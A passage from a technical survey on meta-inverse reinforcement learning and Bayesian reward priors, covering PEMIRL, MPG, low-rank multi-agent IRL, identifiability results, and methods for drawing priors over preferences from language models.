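$$D(s,a,m) = \frac{e^{f(s,a,m)}}{e^{f(s,a,m)} + \pi(a \mid s,m)},$$

which estimates the probability that a step came from the demonstrator and not from the policy. Training the classifier raises $f$ on steps that demonstrators take more often than the policy does. The policy then moves towards those steps, until the classifier can no longer tell the two apart.

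So far nothing makes $m$ matter. Training could end with a single average reward for all tasks that doesn't depend on $m$ at all. Yu and colleagues therefore add a term that is a lower bound on the mutual information between the task and the behaviour, leaving out a constant:

$$L_{\text{info}} = \mathbb{E}_{m,\ \tau \sim p_f(\cdot \mid m)}\big[\log q(m \mid \tau)\big].$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory that the learned reward would produce for task $m$. Suppose half of the users want the cup on the desk and half want it by the sofa. If the reward doesn't depend on $m$, the best possible guess from the robot's route gives each task probability one half, and the term is $\log 0.5 = -0.69$. If the reward sends the robot to the desk for one value of $m$ and to the sofa for the other, the route identifies the task with certainty and the term rises to 0. Separating rewards B and C in the original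 room doesn't raise the term, because the route doesn't show which of them produced it.

One round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw some demonstrations and use the inference network to guess $m$ for each.
2. Run the policy in the simulator with each guessed $m$.
3. Adjust the inference network to recover $m$ better from these runs, and adjust the reward so that the runs reveal $m$ more clearly.
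4. Adjust the reward to separate the demonstrations from the runs, and adjust the policy to make that harder.

For a new task, PEMIRL's inference network estimates $m$ from one demonstration. PEMIRL feeds this estimate into the reward network, without the gradient steps MandRIL uses to adapt its reward. A new policy can then train on the resulting reward.

Yu and colleagues tested this on four simulated problems with continuous movement: steering a point through a maze, walking with a four-legged "ant", sweeping an object and pushing a mug. Three had 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks. The ant had only two tasks, walking forwards and backwards, so it mainly tests whether the method recognises a direction, not whether it generalises to new tasks. When the dynamics stayed the same, PEMIRL did about as well as methods that imitate the demonstration without learning a usable reward. On mug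 pushing, its average return was −27.2, compared with −27.6 and −28.1 for the two imitation methods.

The reward became useful when the experimenters changed the environment after the demonstration. They moved the maze's barrier to the other side, or shortened and disabled two of the ant's legs. The average returns, where higher is better, were:

| | Maze, barrier moved | Ant, two legs disabled |
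|---|---|---|
| Expert | −5.4 | 331.2 |
| New policy trained on PEMIRL's reward | −9.0 | 152.6 |
| PEMIRL's original policy | −28.9 | −46.8 |
| Direct imitation | −28.6 | −27.9 |
| New policy trained on one average reward for all tasks | −29.1 | −76.2 |

In the maze, every policy carried over from the old layout headed for the side where the gap used to be. A new policy trained on PEMIRL's reward found the new route. In a separate set of maze runs, removing the information term lowered the return from −14.1 to −39.2, which is worse than imitation, so PEMIRL needs the term.

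The form of the reward network helps too. It adds a reward that depends only on the state and $m$ to a shaping term of the kind Ng, Harada and Russell described. The shaping term can absorb information about the demonstrated path that would mislead in a new layout. This form suits the maze because the true reward there is mostly the distance to the goal. The demonstrators were also simulated agents, trained on the true reward. The method needs a lot of simulated practice, about 32 million steps to train on the maze tasks and another 5.4 million to train a new policy once the barrier has moved. Training the new policy with the true reward took 4 million steps.

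*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) applies the same scheme, with the same assumptions about missing labels, to games among very large populations. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Tamboli and colleagues, 2023) extends the scheme to long tasks that break into stages. In its method, MH-AIRL, a high-level policy chooses a skill at each step and a low-level policy turns the skill into an action. Demonstrations of different tasks can then train the same skill, without labels for tasks or skills. MH-AIRL beat PEMIRL on four multi-stage problems. In a simulated kitchen it scored 353 points, compared with 400 for the expert and 84 for a version without the task variable. But at test time the experimenters gave the robot the new task's variable instead of having it infer one from a demonstration,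 and they evaluated the policies and skills, not the reward. The method also trains five networks at once, and balancing them took careful tuning.

### MPG: practising only in the new task

In PEMIRL's experiments, all the tasks of one problem share their dynamics, so one simulator serves them all. One simulator wouldn't work for recordings from many different rooms. Liu and Zhang's MPG (Multitask discriminator Proximity-Guided IRL) needs only recordings of the other tasks, and the robot practises only in the new task's environment. Unlike PEMIRL, MPG needs those recordings to be sorted by task.

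MPG's reward has two parts. One is a *discriminator* $d(\tau,s,a)$, a network that takes a whole demonstration $\tau$ and a single step, and estimates the probability that an expert doing the demonstrated task would take that step. It trains on matched and mismatched pairs. A demonstration of closing a door matches a step from another demonstration of closing a door, but not a step from a demonstration of hammering. Any demonstration paired with a step from the robot's own practice is also a mismatch. The other tasks act as a prior by teaching the network to recognise when a step fits a demonstration, so it can score steps in a new task from a handful of demonstrations.

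Counting the robot's own practice as mismatches also matters. DVD, one of the baselines, trains a similar discriminator in advance and then leaves it fixed. It averaged 14.6% success, which Liu and Zhang attribute to policies exploiting the fixed reward's errors.

A discriminator gives little guidance to a robot that has strayed far from anything an expert would do, because it scores every nearby step close to zero. MPG's other part, the *proximity function* $p(s)$, estimates how many steps it takes to get from state $s$ back to a state that an expert would visit. (Despite its name, a larger value means further away.) It solves

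$$\max_p\ \mathbb{E}\,[p(s_t)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad p(s_t) \le p(s_{t+1}) + \zeta, \qquad p(s_e) = 0,$$

where the first constraint applies to every move $s_t \to s_{t+1}$ the robot has made in practice, the states $s_e$ come from the demonstrations, and $\zeta$ is the cost of one step. Suppose that the robot has once got from some state to a demonstrated one in three steps, and another time in five. The constraints cap $p$ at $3\zeta$ along the short path and at $5\zeta$ along the long one. The largest value that satisfies both is $3\zeta$, the length of the shortest known path. In practice, the algorithm penalises violations instead of forbidding them. It also adds states to the expert set when the discriminator is more than 80 or 90% confident about the robot's step there, which lets the other tasks influence $p$ too.

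The full reward is the sum

$$\tilde R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = d(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,\big[p(s_t) - p(s_{t+1})\big].$$

Liu and Zhang use $\zeta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 100$, so a step towards the expert's states adds 0.1 to the reward and a step away subtracts 0.1. For a fixed $p$, the second part is potential shaping without discounting, so the robot can't gain anything by moving away and coming back.

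MPG was tested on nine simulated tasks: a maze, stacking coloured blocks, and seven tasks in which a robot arm works doors, drawers, levers and buttons while the positions of the table, the objects and the arm vary. The robot had between 2 and 25 demonstrations of the new task, and 200 of each of three to ten other tasks. MPG succeeded 81.2% of the time on average. This is 24.7 points higher than the average obtained by picking the best of nine baselines separately for each task. The best single baseline averaged 40.7%. MPG's lead varied a lot between tasks. It opened doors 97.0% of the time, against 50.2% for the next best method. On locking doors it got 57.6%, against 52.0%, with a confidence interval of about 32 points on either side, and in the maze another method did slightly better.

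PEMIRL, one of the baselines, averaged 11.0%. All the methods had a fixed training budget, and PEMIRL had to use its budget to learn every task. Most of the others also started from a policy pretrained by imitation, which PEMIRL cannot use. The low score is therefore evidence that meta-training is an inefficient way to learn one task, but it is little evidence of how well a hidden variable captures the goal.

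Varying the data gives more evidence that the other tasks work as a prior. Without their demonstrations, MPG did about as well in most environments as with the proximity function alone. Going from two to four other tasks helped with block stacking, but going from four to eight did not, and the number made almost no difference to lever pulling. With 200 demonstrations of the new task, MPG averaged 85% over five tasks, compared with 70% for three standard methods, but on some tasks it no longer had a clear advantage.

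MPG lacks one of the main attractions of IRL, a reward that can be reused. The discriminator and the proximity function both change along with the policy during practice, and Liu and Zhang acknowledge that the finished reward cannot train a new policy from scratch. So if someone rearranges the kitchen, the reward may not carry over. The recordings must also come from the same robot in the same kind of setting, so videos of people can't be used.

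### Low-rank IRL: filling the gaps in what each agent did

Sometimes practice isn't possible. A transport agency that wants to close a train line has records of where its passengers go, and needs to predict how each would travel afterwards. Many would switch to routes they had rarely used, where their own records provide little evidence of what they like. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies $N$ agents who live in the same environment but have different rewards, and uses each agent's records to fill the gaps in the others'.

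They start from choices, not rewards. For agent $i$ in state $s$, the *logit* of an action $a$ is the logarithm of how much more likely the agent is to choose $a$ than a fixed reference action $a_0$. The method assumes that every agent's logits are a weighted sum of the same $k$ *basis functions* $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_k$:

$$\log\frac{\pi_i(a \mid s)}{\pi_i(a_0 \mid s)} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} W_{ij}\,\phi_j(s,a).$$

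The basis functions and the weights $W_{ij}$ are fitted together to all the records. With $k=4$, four weights describe everything specific to an agent. A penalty on the squares of the weights and basis functions acts as a Gaussian prior, much like Gleave and Habryka's but centred on zero.

An example with one basis function shows how this fills a gap. Suppose one person's logit for passing a table on the left rather than the right is 2 in the kitchen and 1 in the hall. Another person's logit is 1 in the kitchen, and we have no data for them in the hall. The second person's logits must be a fixed multiple of the first person's, in this case half, so their predicted logit in the hall is 0.5, or a 62% chance of passing on the left.

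This works only if the records cover the right combinations of agent and state. Tran and colleagues' *coverage condition* requires that any error compatible with the low-rank structure show up in at least one recorded combination. At a minimum, the agents who visit a given state must differ enough to reveal all $k$ directions of preference, and each agent must visit states that reveal all of its own weights. Thousands of visits to the hall by people with the same tastes would reveal only one direction. To test this, the experimenters deleted records of the agents who contributed most to one direction in certain states. The error in that direction grew with the number of deletions, and it grew more than when they deleted the same number of records without regard to direction.

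### Why k inversions are enough, and what they assume

The remaining job is to turn choices into rewards. Cao and colleagues showed that a policy in one environment leaves one number per state undetermined. Tran and colleagues remove this freedom by assuming that a known weighted average of the rewards in each state has a known value, the same for every agent:

$$\sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\, r_i(s,a) = g(s).$$

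In the experiments, $\mu$ gives all actions equal weight and $g$ is zero, so the rewards in every state average to zero. With this *normalisation*, exactly one reward fits each policy, and it is a linear function of the logarithm of the policy plus a constant. The economists' convention of fixing the reward of one action is the special case in which $\mu$ puts all its weight on that action.

Most of the computation goes into evaluating that function, because it requires separating an action's immediate reward from the value of where the action leads. But the function is linear, so its value for a weighted sum of basis functions is the same weighted sum of its values for each one. We therefore only need to do this *reward inversion* once for each basis function, then combine the results using each agent's weights. For 128 agents and four basis functions, that means 4 inversions instead of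 128.

The method applies the inversion to the logits, which differ from the log-probabilities by a term that makes the probabilities add up to 1. That term is not linear in the weights, and dropping it changes the reward whenever actions affect which state comes next. Tran and colleagues' guarantees cover the exact calculation, which keeps the term, but all their main experiments use the logits. When they compared the two in 12 settings, the exact calculation recovered the reward better in five, the logits did better in five, and two showed no difference.

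The normalisation is harder to check because it concerns the part of the reward that choices don't reveal. Suppose standing in a wet hallway is unpleasant whatever one does there. The normalisation doesn't allow the rewards in that state to be low on average, so the method moves the penalty to the actions that lead into the hallway. This predicts the same choices in the old building. But if a different door leads to the hallway after a renovation, the penalty stays attached to the old door and the prediction can be wrong. Tran and colleagues list relaxing the shared normalisation as future work. They also assume that all agents follow the maximum-entropy model with the same degree of rationality.

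### How well the gaps are filled

Tran and colleagues tested the method on three simulated problems: collecting coloured objects in four rooms, driving on a motorway, and a recommender system (RecSim) whose users lose interest in a topic after enough clicks. They measured the correlation between the recovered and the true normalised reward in states that the records show only for other agents, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation. With 128 agents, the averages were:

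| Problem | Decisions per agent | Low-rank | Each agent separately | Four groups of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 100 | 0.84 | −0.10 | 0.82 |
| Motorway | 500 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Four rooms | 100 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Four rooms | 500 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Recommender | 100 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Recommender | 500 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

The "separately" column is GenPQR, which uses the same reward inversion on one agent at a time. The last column adapts Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' grouping method. On the motorway, grouping does as well as the low-rank method once there are many agents, but elsewhere four groups are too coarse. The low-rank method's 0.53 in the four rooms is far from the true reward. The problems also suit the low-rank method, because the experimenters built all the true rewards from four features and gave the method four basis functions. The match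 isn't exact, because planning can make agents' choices more complicated than the rewards behind them. Recovery worsened gradually with too few basis functions, and having too many did no harm.

Only the recommender experiment tests whether the rewards predict behaviour in a changed environment, because plausible changes to the other two problems did not clearly push the agents into unfamiliar states. The experimenters made each user's favourite topic appear less often and trained new policies on the recovered rewards. They measured returns on a scale where 100 points is the best possible. For every additional 10% of time that a user spent in states missing from that user's own records, the return fell by 17.6 points with GenPQR and 17.1 with IQ-Learn, both of which treat agents separately. With the low-rank method, the return did not fall measurably (the estimate is a rise of 2.6 points,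 with an interval from −3.2 to 8.3).

The shortcut also saves run time, which grew as $N^{0.21}$ between 8 and 128 agents. Sixteen times as many agents took about 1.8 times as long, whereas the separate methods took roughly 16 times as long. At 128 agents, the low-rank method was about 13 times faster than GenPQR on the motorway task, 6 times faster on the four-rooms task and 4 times faster on the recommender task. For agents added later, the basis functions can stay fixed, and only the $k$ weights need fitting. Learning the basis functions from 128 agents instead of 8 raised the correlation for these new agents by about 0.15, so the shared basis works as a learned prior in the same sense as MandRIL's starting weights. Nobody has yet tested the method on records of real people.

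The table sets out what each method must be given.

| Method | About the new task or agent | About the others | Environments | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MandRIL | A few demonstrations | Demonstrations sorted by task | All of them, with known dynamics | One starting point suits all tasks |
| PEMIRL | One demonstration | Unsorted demonstrations | Simulators for the training tasks and the new one | Tasks differ only in reward |
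| MH-AIRL | The task's hidden variable | Unsorted demonstrations | Simulators for the training tasks | Tasks share skills |
| MPG | 2 to 25 demonstrations in the tests | Demonstrations sorted by task, from the same robot | Practice in the new task only | Fitting a demonstration looks similar across tasks |
| Low-rank IRL | Records of choices in some states | Records sorted by agent, from one shared environment | No practice, but known dynamics for the changed environment | Choices combine $k$ shared patterns, and the average reward in each state is known |

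## What can demonstrations of other tasks not settle?

Some of the doubt about the cup user's reward came from a shortage of data, and demonstrations of other tasks help with that, as MandRIL's lead with fewer than ten demonstrations shows. No prior learned from behaviour can settle the scale of a reward or remove potential shaping, because behaviour reveals neither. Other tasks can distinguish avoiding the laptop (B) from passing on the left (C) only if the laptop stands somewhere else in some of them.

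### Why more tasks may not break a tie

A learner that fits a prior $\psi$ to the demonstrations $D_1,\dots,D_M$ of $M$ tasks looks for a prior that makes them probable:

$$P(D_1,\dots,D_M \mid \psi) = \prod_{m=1}^{M} \int P(D_m \mid R)\,\psi(R)\,dR.$$

Suppose B and C predict the same behaviour in every training home. Then $P(D_m \mid B) = P(D_m \mid C)$ for every $m$, so moving probability from B to C changes none of the factors. A prior that gives B nine tenths of their combined probability fits the demonstrations as well as one that gives B one tenth, however many homes the learner has seen.

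In the earlier example, the robot reached odds of 9 to 1 for B after eight homes because the laptop was in a different place in each. If the laptop had been on the right in all eight, the robot's flat belief about the share of people with B would have stayed flat, and the robot would have entered the ninth home with even odds.

The algorithms still return a ranking, but something other than the data determines it. In the earlier two-weight example, MandRIL's inner steps never changed the gap between the laptop penalty and the left-side bonus. If all the training homes have the laptop on the right, the outer steps cannot change it either, so the gap keeps its random initial value. A penalty on squared weights would instead make the two weights equal. Tran and colleagues' normalisation and the form of PEMIRL's reward network also determine what the data leave open, and an engineer chooses all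 three.

### When varied environments identify the reward

Several theorems give conditions under which behaviour does fix the reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies a learner that can set every transition probability and see the demonstrator's full policy in each environment it builds. The result assumes that the demonstrator always acts optimally and that the reward depends only on the state. The learner first pairs up the states and, within each pair, lets the demonstrator stay put or switch to the other state. These choices halve the candidates for the best state, and repeating the process finds it. The same procedure finds the worst state. For every other state, the learner then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the demonstrator is indifferent.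 With 100 states, about 21 environments give every reward to within 1% of the range, apart from the overall scale and an added constant.

One environment can be enough if the learner knows that the reward depends only on the state. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that if the true reward is state-only and the environment satisfies a condition they call decomposability, a state-only reward that fits the demonstrator gives the right policy under any other transition probabilities. Cao and colleagues point out that this condition is too weak on some readings, and give an exact version. Two states are linked if the demonstrator could reach either of them in one step from the same state. When moves are deterministic, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if chains of these links connect all the states.

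On a chessboard where every move goes to a neighbouring square, the links never connect black squares to white ones. Adding a point to every black square and subtracting $1/\gamma$ from every white one therefore changes no choice. If the piece can also wait on its square, the links do connect the two colours, and the same change would affect its choices. The cup room has the same problem as the board without waiting. Every route passes the table exactly once, on one side or the other, and C is B with 1.79 points added on both sides, so B and C lead to the same choices.

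For rewards that also depend on the action, Cao and colleagues' result needs two demonstrators who share a reward but face different environments or discount factors. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that these demonstrators still cannot rule out a new reward if shaping the shared reward produces it in both environments, with one potential in the first and another in the second.

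*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a test that a computer can run. For two environments with 10 states and 4 actions, the unknowns are the long-run values of the 10 states in each environment, 20 in all. Because the reward must be the same in both environments, each of the 40 pairs of state and action gives one equation. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank 19, one less than the number of unknowns. The test extends to any number of demonstrators, provided they all share the reward and the learner knows their policies and their degree of rationality.

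Rolland and colleagues also proved that no number of demonstrators is enough to identify the reward if the state includes something nobody can influence, such as the weather. A user may enjoy carrying cups on sunny days, but their choices can't reveal this because none of them affects the weather.

Passing the rank test does not guarantee that a reward learned from a finite number of demonstrations will transfer to a new environment. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, two actions and demonstrations from two environments. Actions do not affect the next state in one environment and barely affect it in the other. The demonstrators therefore act nearly at random, and the exact opposite of the true reward fits their behavior almost perfectly. The two environments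 pass the rank test, yet a policy optimized for the reversed reward does very badly in a third environment where actions matter.

One remedy is to measure how different two environments are. In each environment, behaviour cannot reveal certain changes to the reward, and the measure is an angle $\theta$ between the two sets of such changes. The bound on the loss in a new environment is proportional to $1/\sin^2(\theta/2)$, so it is about 66 times as large at 10 degrees as at 90.

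These theorems concern one reward in several environments, whereas meta-IRL usually involves several rewards. They don't apply to Yu and colleagues' method, whose tasks share their dynamics, or to Tran and colleagues' method, whose agents share one environment. They can apply to homes with different layouts, but only for the preferences that the occupants share.

### Who chooses the environments

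Recordings from real homes show only the layouts that people happen to have. Someone who worries about a laptop may keep it well away from the usual routes, and then the recordings contain few rooms where B and C can be distinguished. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) showed in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner can identify the reward if it picks the tasks itself, but can only limit the number of mistakes it makes if an adversary picks them.

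In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose from a fixed set of environments. It first cycles through all of them to get a rough estimate of the reward, then asks for each new demonstration in the environment where behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In a test with 100 mazes, a version without the warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling through the mazes did with 100. This version often picked mazes that cannot be solved. When every goal is walled off, the demonstrator wanders evenly, which shows that no reachable square is worth more than the others.

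Villin and colleagues also trained on sets of ten small random environments and measured the worst loss over 1,000 environments that the learner had never seen. Each method had 100 demonstrations. The losses, multiplied by 100, were:

| Method | Evenly varied training set | Unevenly varied training set |
|---|---|---|
| IRL in one fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the moves from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
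| IRL, cycling through all ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, choosing each environment (no warm-up) | 2.86 | 12.63 |

With demonstrations from only one environment, inferring a reward transferred worse than copying the demonstrated behavior. Nearly all of the improvement in the evenly varied set came from the variety of environments, while choosing environments well mattered more in the uneven set. Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks with more demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveals, so more demonstrations in those environments cannot reduce it.

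### A shared habit that looks like a shared value

All these theorems assume that people act on their rewards, apart from random mistakes of a known kind. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't follow this model. An invented example shows how a learned prior can lead a system to mistake such a departure for a preference.

In every training home, a carpet lies between the kitchen and the living room. Walking round it takes 1 point more effort than crossing it. The demonstrators walk round it 95% of the time, purely out of habit, and none of them would mind if a robot crossed. The learner's model doesn't account for habits, so the learner attributes the detours to a carpet penalty $c$. Under that model, going round is $e^{c-1}$ times as probable as crossing. The observed ratio is 19 to 1, so $c = 1 + \ln 19 = 3.94$. Suppose the penalties inferred in different homes vary around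 this value with a standard deviation of 0.3. Data from more homes of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but would not bring it closer to the true penalty, which is 0.

The robot enters a new house where the carpet fills the hallway, and the way round, through the garden, loses 3 points. Because the learned carpet penalty of 3.94 is more than 3, the robot carries the cup through the garden. The new user doesn't have the habit and always crosses the carpet. With a Gaussian prior of mean 3.94 and standard deviation 0.3, the robot needs 21 demonstrations before the most probable carpet penalty falls below 3. A robot without data from other homes would have crossed the carpet from the start. If the new user does have the habit, the demonstrations agree with the prior and don't correct the error.

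Homes with different detours would expose it. Amin and Singh use the same idea in a maze where an agent always heads for one square. A second square on the way may or may not be rewarding as well, and moving the walls shows at what distances the agent settles for it instead. In the carpet case, suppose the habit is strong enough to ignore the cost of the detour:

| Home | Walks round, if the penalty is real | Walks round, out of habit | Penalty inferred from the habit |
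|---|---|---|---|
| Detour costs 1 | 95% | 95% | 3.94 |
| Detour costs 3 | 72% | 95% | 5.94 |
| Detour costs 5 | 26% | 95% | 7.94 |
| Detour costs 1, carpet removed | 27% | 95% | No carpet to penalise |

No single penalty fits all the rows, so a learner with such data could tell that something is wrong with its model. But it would have to check, because a more flexible reward could fit the data anyway, for example by including a bonus for the usual path. And if users break the habit when the detour is long enough, just as they would with a real penalty, their walking routes cannot show whether habit or a penalty is the cause. Someone would have to ask the users, or see whether they object when a guest crosses the carpet.

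Villin and colleagues extend their guarantees to imperfect demonstrators by adding an error term for how far the demonstrators are from optimal, and so do Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour. This limits the damage from a demonstrator's mild habit, but it doesn't help the learner detect the habit.

### New tasks from somewhere else

The robot in the hallway is slow to learn because its prior implies that people who don't mind carpets are very rare. That prior would be reasonable if the new user came from the same population as the others. Yu and colleagues assume this in their problem definition, where the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks. If the robot moves to a region where most people cross carpets, it will start out just as confident that a new user avoids them, and it will usually be wrong.

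There is little evidence on how badly this goes in practice. The tests of MandRIL and PEMIRL changed the objects, maps or dynamics, but the test tasks kept the structure of the training tasks. Hejna and Sadigh's door-closing robot, whose prior favoured gripping the handle over a quick shove, is the clearest failure among the experiments described so far, and even there the prior only slowed learning. Villin and colleagues' unseen environments change the dynamics but not the reward, so they provide little evidence about users with different preferences.

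### How much of this matters in practice?

One defense of learned priors is that most of the ambiguity a robot meets comes from a shortage of data, and that the ambiguity more data would not remove rarely affects what the robot does. Some of the theory supports this. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward learned from a single demonstrator stays nearly as good in environments close enough to the original. Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition under which demonstrations in two environments are enough to learn a reward that works in a third, even if the reward is not identifiable. Roughly, demonstrations in the third environment must add no further information about the reward.

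They tested this in a grid where wind pushes the agent. The agent can't control the wind, so the reward is never identifiable, but demonstrations under four wind patterns were enough to plan optimally under any other pattern. The same happened in a model of company investment, where productivity changes at random. In that model, telling the learner that the reward combines three known quantities (sales, capital and investment) made the reward exactly identifiable.

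The reply is convincing for a robot that moves between similar homes, and Tran and colleagues' success at filling gaps in each agent's records supports it. But it addresses ambiguity between rewards, so it does not help when the model mistakes a habit for a reward. It also depends on the new home being similar in the right respect. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's angles can measure that similarity, but computing them requires estimating the transition probabilities in both homes.

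## How is a prior over rewards obtained from a language model?

Text may distinguish avoiding the laptop (reward B) from passing on the left (reward C) even where the recorded homes do not. People write about drinks ruining laptops far more often than about which side of a table they like to pass, so a language model can favour B before the robot has seen any home. Using this preference in Bayes' rule requires getting a probability from the model and deciding where in the rule it belongs.

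### Where a pretrained model can enter Bayes' rule

A pretrained model can play six roles in reward inference. The user's later behaviour can correct different mistakes in each.

| The model supplies | In the cup task | What later demonstrations can correct |
|---|---|---|
| The prior | Odds of 9 to 1 for B over C | A wrong ranking of rewards that predict different behaviour, but not of tied ones |
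| Proposals | A list of candidate rewards | Bad candidates lose out, but a missing reward stays missing |
| The likelihood | How probable a remark or a route is under B | Nothing, because the error returns with every observation |
| The features | "Distance to the laptop matters" | The weight of each listed feature, but not an omission |
| Starting weights | The network from which reward training begins | Whatever the training data determine |
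| A verdict | "Take the left route", with the demonstrations in the prompt | It depends on how well the model updates on its prompt |

When a language model only proposes rewards, a separate calculation, such as one using a planner, checks each reward against the behaviour. If each proposal has a 10% chance of being the right reward, there is a 12% chance that 20 independent proposals all miss it, and no demonstration can then recover it. Yan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, analysed the same scheme for actions. Their language model suggests a few actions, and the program picks one with a probability that grows exponentially with its estimated long-run reward. They proved that as the number of suggestions grows, this becomes an exact Bayesian update with the language model as the prior. Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*,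 has the language model write whole statistical models from an informal description of a problem, then takes a weighted average of their conclusions.

Errors in the likelihood accumulate. Suppose a user's remarks have nothing to do with laptops, but the model rates each one 1.2 times as probable under B as under C. After 20 remarks, the odds of B over C have grown 38-fold. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which uses a language model to weigh search results and forecast events, multiplies the summed log ratios by a tempering coefficient. A coefficient of one half would reduce the 38-fold increase to about 6-fold. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) also uses the user's words as evidence, updating a distribution over a traveller's flight preferences after each request.

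In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), the language model asks the user questions and then predicts the user's preferences from the transcript, without inferring an explicit distribution over rewards.

### Reading a probability from a language model

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. One can therefore write "When carrying a cup, people prefer to" and compare the probabilities of "avoid the laptop" and "pass on the left". But the result depends on the wording. "Keep away from the computer" describes the same reward as "avoid the laptop" and takes some of its probability, and a longer phrase tends to get a lower probability because the probabilities of its tokens multiply. It is also unclear whether token probabilities match the beliefs that determine what the model does, as Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues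 (2025) point out in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*

Another option is to ask the model the same question many times and count the answers, but the answers vary too little. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) asked a model eight times about each traveller's preferences and used the spread of the answers as the uncertainty. This prior was too narrow to learn from. After six real choices, its log-loss (the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the option the user picked) was 0.765, versus 0.624 for a prior with a fixed, wider spread. *AutoElicit* (2024) varies the wording of the prompt. It combines ten phrasings of the model's role with ten of the request, gets a mean and a standard deviation from each combination, and fits one Gaussian to the 100 answers.

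Asking for a whole distribution directly is simpler. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, asked language models to estimate 178 statistics, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a given range of blood mercury. They combined the conditions at random to make it unlikely that the answers were in the training text. They then compared the estimates of o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, with estimates from small samples of the real data:

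| Data | Prior beats 5 real samples | Prior beats 30 real samples | Prior plus 5 samples beats 5 samples alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 37% | 9% | 71% |
| Company finance | 51% | 51% | 70% |
| Health | 74% | 38% | 70% |

The priors are rough but worth having when data are scarce. The models' stated confidence is less useful. All the model families tended to overestimate, and in the finance data even the best models needed three standard deviations on either side of the mean to cover 80% of the true values, whereas a well-calibrated Gaussian needs 1.3. Changing the prompt, the sampling temperature or the way of asking made no important difference. Arcanjo and colleagues found the same problem with preferences, and had to widen the model's ranges about 16-fold before learning with the prior was as fast as with a fixed-spread prior.

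Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, infer a model's prior from repeated predictions instead of asking for it directly. To find GPT-4's prior over men's lifespans, they told it a man's current age and asked how long he would live. If it answered 80, they drew a new age at random between 1 and 80, asked again in a fresh prompt, and repeated this 12 times in each of 100 chains. After enough rounds, a Bayesian who answers by sampling from the posterior will give answers distributed like the prior, because the procedure alternates between sampling a hypothesis given the data and sampling data given the hypothesis. This is Gibbs sampling, a standard way to draw from their joint distribution.

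The priors Zhu and Griffiths recovered looked much like those of people in the same tasks. They also predicted GPT-4's judgements about what causes what, with a correlation of 0.86 for causes that produce an effect and 0.79 for causes that prevent one, but a uniform prior already reached 0.85 and 0.72. The method also assumes that a language model treats its prompt as a Bayesian would. A theorem supports this for an ideal predictor trained on a particular kind of synthetic data, but *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that it doesn't cover arbitrary prompts. *Everything Is Prediction*, a review, reports that real models' predictions change with the order of the examples, which shouldn't matter to a Bayesian when the examples are independent.

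### OPEN: a prior that chooses the questions

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) presents OPEN, a system that learns what news a person likes to read. GPT-4 handles the language and a small statistical model does the inference.

1. GPT-4 lists ten features of articles, such as whether the article discusses science, and ranks them by importance.
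2. Each feature gets a weight with a Gaussian prior centred on zero. The higher GPT-4 ranks the feature, the wider the prior.
3. The program considers every question of the form "would you rather read an article with these two features or one with those two?" There are 990 of them, and it picks the most informative.
4. GPT-4 puts the question into words and makes up an example article for each option.
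5. The program updates the weights with the answer. It keeps many sampled sets of weights, counts each in proportion to the probability it gave to the answer, fits a Gaussian to the result and draws a new collection.

In step 3, the value of a question $q$ is its expected information gain,

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H[\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[\theta \mid y, q]\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y$ for the answer, and the entropy $H$ measures uncertainty. A question that everyone would answer the same way gains nothing.

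Here, the language model's prior encodes only which features people feel strongly about, not whether they like or dislike them. Before the first answer, the program therefore gives both articles in any pair the same chance of being preferred.

Between 39 and 48 people in each condition answered questions for five minutes and then chose between the articles in 15 pairs from the *New York Times*. OPEN did best: given the same answers, its statistical model predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did, and its questions were more useful than the pairwise questions GPT-4 generated alone. People's own rankings of the features predicted their choices less well than the learned weights.

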